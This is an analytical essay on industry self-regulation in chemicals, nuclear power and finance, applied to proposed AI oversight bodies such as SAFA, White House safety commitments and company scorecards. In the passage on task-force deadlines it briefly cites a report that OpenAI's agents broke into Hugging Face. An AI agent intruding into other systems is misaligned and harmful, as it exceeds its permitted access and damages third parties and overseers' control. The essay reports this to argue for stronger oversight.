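Public reporting relies on outsiders to react. In a well-known example, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the apparent fall in admissions came from a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. The example is therefore in doubt as evidence that publicity works. It also differs from most reporting on AI because inspectors graded the restaurants, whereas AI companies usually assess themselves.

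California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. An industry body can use the law by writing guidance that members can copy into their frameworks, because the state can then enforce recommendations that were otherwise voluntary.

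### Responsible Care before and after outside checks

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied test of a weakly enforced pledge. From 1988, members of the industry's association signed principles and agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish each company's results. The association could expel a company that fell short, but in practice it relied on persuasion.

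Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They weighted the toxic releases that each plant reported between 1987 and 1996 by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and industry. After the programme started, the companies that joined improved more slowly than those outside it.

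That comparison can't fully separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to do so in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used regulatory pressures that made a firm more likely to join but should not have directly changed a plant's emissions. They found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of the average decline.

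The method assumes that those pressures affected emissions only by pushing firms to join. This is questionable, because an official who presses a company to join may well press its plants to cut emissions too. But two studies with different methods failed to find the improvement that members had promised.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013 and by the same two economists, estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of about 69%. A likely reason the programme did better on accidents than on routine emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. If so, an AI body should expect voluntary guidance to work better for protecting a developer's own models from theft than for preventing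 slow or scattered harm to the public, and it should reserve its strongest measures for that harm.

Weak programmes can also attract the wrong members. A heavy polluter's reputation gains more from membership than a clean company's does, and if nobody checks what members do, joining is just as easy for the polluter. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes run by four American trade associations in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). The forest and paper association had shown that it would expel companies, and its programme, unlike Responsible Care, tended to attract cleaner firms. One would expect the threat of expulsion to have this effect, but four programmes in different industries are too few to prove that it did.

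The chemical association made certification by outside auditors compulsory in the mid-2000s. The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they can't show whether this helped. It may not have, because the auditors certify a management system, meaning a company's procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. A plant can follow its procedures and still emit as much as before. An AI audit has the same weakness if the auditor confirms that a developer held a safety review but doesn't repeat any of the tests.

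### Who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

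Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, which suggests that they had been relying on lenient reports.

An AI body could copy the whole arrangement by collecting the fees, assigning an auditor to each company at random and paying another team to repeat a sample of the tests. The experiment changed several things at once, so a body that copies only one of them may not get the same results. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring whether a model is safe, and few people are qualified to check a frontier model. With only five or six competent firms to choose from, the body would have to rely less on random assignment and more on the ban on auditors selling other services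 to the same client.

### The nuclear institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Admirers of self-regulation cite INPO more often than any other example. The fullest account of its early years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Its team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who spend about two weeks watching crews in the control room, following maintenance jobs and reading records. These loaned staff are hard to fool because they run similar plants, and they may also take better practices home. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant.

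INPO's detailed reports are confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit problems. But at an annual meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how each other's plants had scored. Rees describes how uncomfortable this was for those with the lowest scores. They had to face people whose opinion they cared about, and whose plants might have to close if a low-scoring plant had a serious accident.

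Insurance gave utilities another incentive besides avoiding embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. Federal rules require plant owners to carry insurance, so a company that left INPO would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", backed INPO's efforts with its power to close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a blunt letter blaming the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Pressure from other chief executives had not been enough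 at Peach Bottom, and INPO became much more persuasive after the regulator acted.

INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during its first decade, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Inspections by INPO and the commission did not prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

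Research on other industries supports the view that a regulator helps. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep it, which weakens the hope that self-regulation will reform the worst companies.

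Other industries have found INPO difficult to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a similar institute. It noted that oil companies compete more and guard their technology more closely than electric utilities, many of which had local monopolies. It also warned against using the American Petroleum Institute, because it was the industry's main lobbyist. The industry still set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

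### How FINRA gets its power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines and fines firms, and can expel them or bar individuals from the industry. Its members fund it, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board.

FINRA can do this because a 1938 act of Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and required registered associations to discipline members who broke their rules or securities law. Since 1983 nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public has had to belong to such an association, and for most of them FINRA is the only choice. Most brokers therefore can't leave FINRA and stay in business, whereas a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and go on making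 chemicals.

The SEC also controls the self-regulator, FINRA. FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC for approval, and the SEC can amend the rules itself, inspect FINRA, overturn its penalties and remove its officers for misconduct. Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This gives small firms some protection if larger ones try to use the rules against them.

Courts have recently treated this supervision as more important. FINRA tried to expel a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion because a private body probably can't use government power this way without government review. If Congress created an AI self-regulator, it would likely need a supervising agency that can hear appeals quickly.

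FINRA has a statute behind it, employs examiners and can expel members, but misconduct persists. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. Some firms seemed to specialise in hiring them. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and most voluntary bodies don't publish comparable records.

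### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he modelled it on FINRA and thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive specialists and computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

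The companies first hoped for federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it and the order stalled. This account comes from 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

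They plan to call the result the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by 6 December 2026. Nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed people, so the details may change.

SAFA's reported tasks are to support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could be the most useful of these, since anyone can now call themselves an AI auditor. If SAFA could withdraw a certificate from an auditor who passed a dangerous model, it could penalize auditors even if it had no way to penalize developers.

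The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but 李 reports that some in the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to run additional tests. How the two would divide the work is unsettled, and developers might choose whichever gave the better result. CAISI could prevent this by requiring developers to send it every SAFA result, including failures.

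Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models are not expected to face assessment in the first round, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold, so three companies would help decide which of their competitors had to undergo costly tests. Leaving Meta out is no better for safety, because the founders would bear costs that a large competitor escaped, which would give them a reason to keep the standards low.

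The people being discussed to lead it include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, so he would have to recuse himself from many decisions. Some of these people had not been approached, and well-known leaders would not make up for missing powers.

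Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. That gap is much easier to see beside the two older institutions.

| | INPO | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where its power comes from | Members' agreement, insurance and a regulator in the background | Federal statute | The founders' agreement |
| Who belongs | Every operator of an American nuclear power plant | Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public | Undecided |
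| Who checks members | Its staff, with engineers from other plants | Its own examiners | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own testers |
| Who learns of a failure | The company, and other chief executives through the grades | The public, in formal disciplinary cases | Undecided |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of membership, which endangers insurance | Expulsion from the business | Not announced |
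| Who supervises the body | Its members, while a federal commission regulates the plants | The SEC | No government agency |

SAFA's founders chose FINRA as their model, but any broker could ignore FINRA if it had no statute behind it. INPO is a more realistic comparison because no law created it. However, INPO had a regulator that could close plants and an insurer that wanted its members inspected, and SAFA so far has neither.

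INPO's peer inspections would also be harder to copy. An operator from a distant utility could inspect Peach Bottom without learning anything that would win customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training systems would see what a competitor wants to know. SAFA will probably need permanent inspectors who agree not to work for a developer for some time after they leave. They would be expensive, and the developers would be trying to hire the same people.

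The American government has some power over AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's present approach to new models as in effect a licensing regime. But SAFA lacks a known connection to that power. The commission's ability to close plants helped INPO because utilities knew roughly what would lead the commission to close one. A developer that fails a SAFA test, however, cannot know whether the government will do anything.

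#### Critics and defenders

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest because it competes with the founders, but his complaint has some merit because the plan would let SAFA choose who faces assessment. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised leaving the industry to police itself. In December Gates called on Congress to create a separate AI regulator.

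One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution, and doubted that another one would solve anything. That doubt is fair in SAFA's case, because three of the Forum's members are founding it to do work that overlaps with the Forum's. A more charitable explanation is that the Forum was never designed to police companies, and having it inspect its members might stop them from sharing warnings.

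The best defence of SAFA is that there was no better alternative in 2026. The federal plan had stalled, the White House had asked the companies to go first, and the companies have the specialists and computing power that testing requires. A voluntary body could work out the tests and train auditors whom a regulator later takes over, which could save time even if the body never disciplines anyone. The risk is that legislators treat its existence as a reason to wait.

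Three bills in Congress, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models, and SAFA's certified auditors might fill that role. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, leaving SAFA with less to do. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so voluntary arrangements would still matter during that long period.

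#### Getting some force without a statute

A private body can sometimes punish rule-breakers effectively if it controls something they need. For example, the large payment card companies jointly set security rules for shops that handle card numbers. Contracts between card companies, banks and shops make these rules binding, although no general federal law does. A shop that breaks them can face financial penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

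SAFA's founders could look for similar leverage. Insurers could require a SAFA-certified audit before covering a developer. Large customers could write the same requirement into their contracts, and a cross-sector body that includes hospitals and banks would be more useful for this than one made up of developers. Members could also each deposit money that they would forfeit for a serious breach, as decided by an outside panel. Losing a $100 million deposit would hurt a large developer more than a critical report would, and the company would have handed over the money before any dispute began.

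The founders should be more careful about using their own market power. Google sells computing to other AI companies, and a joint refusal to supply a developer that failed SAFA's tests would look very like the boycotts that competition law forbids. A member facing expulsion from SAFA should also see the evidence and be able to answer it in front of people who don't work for its competitors. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange because it had cut off two Texas dealers from its members' private telephone wires without telling them why or giving them a hearing.

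### The promises of late 2026

The governments and companies involved have acted without waiting for SAFA. On 4 December King Charles hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, after a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The ten principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

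It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, citing the BBC. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to people who "contributed to the development of the Principles", including participants from those companies and Amazon. The foundation, which ran the confidential discussions behind the text, also states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. It announced no reports, audits or penalties. The principles may influence people who already want to behave well, but a company can support all ten without changing its procedures.

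The American promises are more definite. In September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Reports in December name SpaceX instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the companies named. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points: internal controls on what models can do, staff with enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress.

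Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Like the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, it came with no announced means of enforcement. Trump argued that models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily, and praised the companies' self-policing. Zuckerberg defended the agreement as a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

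Trump's argument about complexity is weak, because complexity is a good reason to pay for expert inspectors rather than do without them. Nuclear reactors are complex too, and INPO dealt with that by borrowing people who ran them.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since tried to hold the companies to the agreement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of his deputies. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

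On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them item by item. For each one, the table adds the least a company could do to meet it and what would be better evidence of a change.

| Deadline | Promise | The least that would meet it | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename a team that already exists | The team's written power to delay a release |
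| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow review | A published scope and completion date |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Give vague or distant dates | Dates and controls that an outsider can check |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Write down current practice | A standard that made the company change something |
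| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Try to arrange a meeting | A summary of what the committee told managers to fix |

The power to delay a release matters because a company can overrule even a capable safety team when a launch is near. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing.

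News reports disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding, while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. Stan writes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse also acknowledges that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, so "binding" seems the wrong word. The FTC chairman's presence could still matter, because if a company falsely announces that an independent auditor is monitoring its models, his agency could treat the announcement as deceptive. However, Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI.

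The companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, but SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist until 2027. The first auditors will therefore start without an agreed qualification. The companies they are checking will also choose and pay them, much as the factories did in Gujarat.

The contracts could make up for some of this. Each should give the auditor access to unreleased models and internal test results, a fixed term during which the company can't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding, and the right to publish a summary that the company can check for secrets but not rewrite. It should also set a completion date, because the task force didn't set one. The auditor should report to the board committee as well as to the managers whose work it examines, and a second firm should repeat a few of its tests. Companies could agree to all of these terms before the end of December,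 and publishing them would cost very little.

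## Judging whether a body changed what organisations do

Even a cross-sector AI body with auditors and penalties needs to find out whether its work changed anything. Five kinds of result are easy to confuse. For example, a body for health AI might recommend that a doctor check every discharge summary an AI system drafts.

| Result | In the hospital example | Usual evidence | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
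| Taking part | The hospital sends someone to meetings | Member lists, attendance | That person may have no influence at the hospital |
| Publishing | The body issues the recommendation | The document | Few people may read it |
| Adoption | The hospital has doctors check the summaries | Written procedures, records of checks | Its doctors may have done so already |
| Changed practice | Doctors check summaries that they would otherwise have sent unread | Comparison with the past and with similar hospitals | They may check too quickly to notice mistakes |
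| Fewer harms | Fewer patients get the wrong drug | Medical records, incident reports | Something else may have caused the fall |

Suppose doctors check every summary at 60 of the body's 100 member hospitals, but 45 of those hospitals had the same rule before the body recommended it. The body can truthfully announce 60% adoption, although at most 15 hospitals changed what they do. Some of those 15 may have changed because of a lawsuit or a new regulation.

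Evidence from AI bodies rarely shows whether they changed practice. The case studies on Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework describe what its supporters do, but the supporters might have done the same without it. Access Now left the Partnership partly because it had not seen member companies change, and outsiders had no measurements to determine whether the companies had changed.

### Sixteen companies with the same promises

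The best available comparison of members and non-members of an industry body comes from promises that companies made to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made theirs in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The government obtained these promises, not an industry body, but six of the 16 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the ten non-members made essentially the same promises.

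The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would help people recognise AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. They would also study AI's risks to society and support its use on problems such as climate change and cancer.

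The White House set out these commitments in three pages, which did not specify how much testing was enough or how anyone would check. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could argue that it had promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every indicator separately. They agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

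A zero means the team found too little public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but never mentions it therefore scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected, so the scores are reasonable for judging public accountability but poor for judging security.

The indicators also mix several of the results in the hospital example. One covers taking part in a forum on safety standards, and all 16 companies earned that point because they belonged to the government's AI safety consortium. Seven cover public reporting, and others cover practices such as paying outsiders to find flaws, but none measures harm.

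The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI, for example, earned credit for a bug bounty programme that it launched in April, before making its promise in July.

Companies also received points for risks they did not create. Anthropic, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI each got four points for labelling AI-made sound and images because their main models didn't produce any. Those four points raised each company's score by 13.3 percentage points, which equals Apple's total score.

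Scores based on the companies' own accounts would have been even higher. Meta counted its published model documents as information sharing, although the commitment on public reporting already covered them. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues did not award a point for either claim.

They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. An industry body could ask every member for such a page, and should require a starting date for each action so that readers can see which actions came after the commitment.

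### Checking the scores

Some figures in the paper disagree with its own company-by-company score tables.

| Figure | In the text or charts | From the score tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe's score | 36.7% in the text, 35% in a chart | 36.7%, or 11 of 30 |
| Anthropic's score | 83.3% | 80%, or 24 of 30 |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% | 22.9% |
| Average for the ten companies outside the Forum | 39.0% | 40.7% |

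Adobe's 35% is the average of its scores on the eight commitments. A commitment with two indicators counts as much as one with seven, so the result differs slightly from weighting all 30 indicators equally.

The two averages for model weights differ in how they treat Palantir. The paper's table gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the team knew, it did not develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) with those three included, and eight (16.7%, which the paper rounds to 17%) without them. The lower figure is the better guide because the default points are not evidence of any company's security. The same three points account for more than half of the difference between the two averages for companies outside the Forum.

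None of these discrepancies changes the main result. The six Forum members average 74.4%, which is 33.7 points above the other ten.

### What could explain a gap of 33.7 points

The gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The six members are also the six highest scorers. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so if membership were unrelated to the scores, the members would have a 1 in 8,008 chance of taking the top six places. But this calculation doesn't show whether the forum improves its members or admits companies that are already better.

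A small part of the gap may come from the scoring. One indicator gives credit for sharing safety information with other companies, and another for belonging to a forum that circulates sensitive information about risks. A company could earn both just by joining the Frontier Model Forum. Two indicators out of 30 are worth 6.7 points, so they can account for at most that much of the gap, leaving at least 27 points. The default points for labelling probably narrow the gap, since four of the five companies named above as receiving them are outside the Forum.

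Selection could explain much more, because several of the 30 indicators measure much the same things as the Forum's safety criterion for admission. Members could therefore score higher than non-members even if joining the Forum did not change what they do.

The commitments also suit the members' business. A company that trains frontier models has a clear reason to test whether they could help someone make biological weapons and to secure their weights. Palantir, by contrast, mostly sells software that runs on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the White House for giving such different companies the same list of commitments.

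Size is a less convincing explanation. Large companies can afford more staff to do safety work and write about it, but Apple, IBM and Nvidia are also very large and average only 38.9%.

The first seven companies to sign average 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 average 42.5%. Six of the first seven are Forum members, so the data can hardly separate belonging to the Forum from signing early, which may reflect keenness or allow more time to act. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July 2023 and scored 36.7%. Its low score fits the idea that membership matters more than early signing, but Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would have done outside the Forum.

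Longer-standing members score higher. The four founders average 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each score 66.7%. By the end of 2024, the founders had belonged for about 17 months and the two newcomers for about seven. If those ten extra months produced the whole difference of 11.7 points, membership raised scores by roughly 1.2 points a month, or 20 points for a founder. Even on that generous assumption, membership would explain only about half of the founders' lead over non-members. The founders may also have been more concerned about safety from the start, which could be why they set up the Forum.

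The Forum may therefore have raised its members' scores by several points, or not at all. Forum members are likely to have more public evidence of safety work than other signatories, but the scores don't show whether joining would make a company do more of that work.

### A second set of scores

Forum members look much less impressive in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and selling their main AI model. The 13 included five Forum members, while Microsoft declined to take part.

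| Forum members | Score | Non-members | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | IBM | 95 |
| Google | 41 | Writer | 72 |
| Amazon | 39 | AI21 Labs | 66 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Mistral | 18 |
| Meta | 31 | Midjourney and xAI | 14 each |

The eight non-members average 42.1 when Alibaba and DeepSeek, which average 29, are included, and the five members average 38.4. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which would lower the members' average by about a point.) Without IBM, the non-members' average drops to 34.6, below the members'. Because removing one company reverses the result, the comparison is little evidence for or against the Forum.

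The two studies can both be right, partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that companies test and protect their models. In the index, 34 of the 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. AI companies face copyright lawsuits over their training data and regard their computing as a trade secret, so they have strong reasons not to disclose this information. The Forum's work on severe risks gives them little reason to start. Members scored slightly better than non-members on how companies manage the use of their models after release.

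The comparison groups differ too. Apple, Palantir and Scale AI lowered the non-members' average in the White House study, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raised it in the index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may demand to know what is in a model before they build a product on it. IBM scored 53.3% in the White House study and 95% in the index.

A company can endorse a practice without disclosing its results, as Google did with the Forum's method for calculating how much computing a company used to train a model. Google told the index team that it endorses the method as a founding member, but it would not publish its own figure because competitors might use it to work out how Google builds its models. Google may well use the method internally, which would count as adoption, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

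Wan and colleagues also considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but knew of no evidence that it does. The scores don't suggest coordination either. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched OpenAI on only 66. Mistral, a French company outside the Forum, matched OpenAI on 77.

#### Why the average fell

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but only part of this is a real decline in openness. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published online by Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, says that the team made several indicators stricter to ensure that disclosures were useful. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

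Companies also made less effort. Fourteen prepared reports for the team in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The team compiled the other six reports itself, and those companies scored about half as much on average as the seven that prepared their own. Some of the information missing from those six reports may have been available only from the companies.

Still, some companies disclosed less on questions that had stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer gave the size of its training data. All five Forum members scored lower than the year before.

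Disclosure about protecting model weights improved. In the White House study, 11 of 16 companies scored zero on this, but eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they prevent theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the index, which led some companies to publish new information. If they are right, an outside scorecard led companies to disclose something that their promise to the White House had not. However, they are judging their own project, and the two studies cover different sets of companies with differently worded indicators. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

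A body that wants its members to be more open could use the same method. It could draft a standard report, complete it for any member that doesn't do so itself, and send that member the result before publishing it. After seeing their first scores, companies in the 2025 index clarified or corrected an average of about 19 disclosures, which raised their scores by nearly ten points.

### Comparing members before and after they join

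Estimating the effect of membership requires knowing how companies behaved before they joined and how similar companies that did not join behaved over the same period. The following example uses invented scores out of 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that joined | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Companies that stayed out | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 | +5 |

Members improved by 20 points and non-members by 15, so the estimated effect of joining is 20 − 15 = 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Looking only at members would put the effect at 20 points, because it ignores the improvement non-members made without joining. Comparing the two groups only afterwards, as one has to do with the White House scores, would put it at ten, because members were already five points ahead.

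The estimate is sound only if the members would also have improved by 15 points had they stayed out. Nobody can observe that, but older scores can make it more or less believable. Suppose that in the year before joining, the future members rose from 30 to 40 while the others rose from 30 to 35. The future members were already gaining five points a year more than the others. If they would have kept doing so without joining, the body added nothing.

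Comparing the two groups requires that no other event affected one more than the other. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to large developers, including most Forum members. If members' scores rose more than other companies' after the law took effect, the law, rather than membership, might be the reason.

A body's membership requirements can also make its effect look too small. If a company writes its first safety guidelines to qualify, the body deserves credit, but that improvement is already included in the "before" score. The first measurement should therefore come before the company applies, or before the body announces its criteria.

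Published guidance creates a similar problem, because anyone can follow it. If non-members gained four of their 15 points by copying the body's guidance, they would have gained only 11 without it. The members' gain of 20 points would then imply an effect of nine points, not the estimated five. An AI body that publishes most of its work should expect some non-members to follow its guidance, and could ask them whether they use its documents.

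The indicators and the kind of evidence must stay the same, and if possible the scorers should not know which companies belong to the body. No indicator should give points for membership. Companies that leave should stay in the calculation, because dropping the worst members from the figures would make the body seem to have improved the rest.

#### Why six members are too few

Even a perfectly designed comparison can include too few companies to show whether a body had an effect. Suppose six companies join and ten stay out, and each company's change typically differs from its group's average by about ten points (a standard deviation of 10). The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimated effect, is then 10 × √(1/6 + 1/10), or about 5.2 points. If the estimated effect were 5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 16, a range that includes both some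 harm and a large benefit.

The study would need about 63 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points. The Frontier Model Forum will never have that many members, but NIST's consortium and techUK are both large enough to run such a study. They would need to score companies before a new programme begins, because scoring them afterwards would give less reliable results. This scoring would cost little compared with running the programme.

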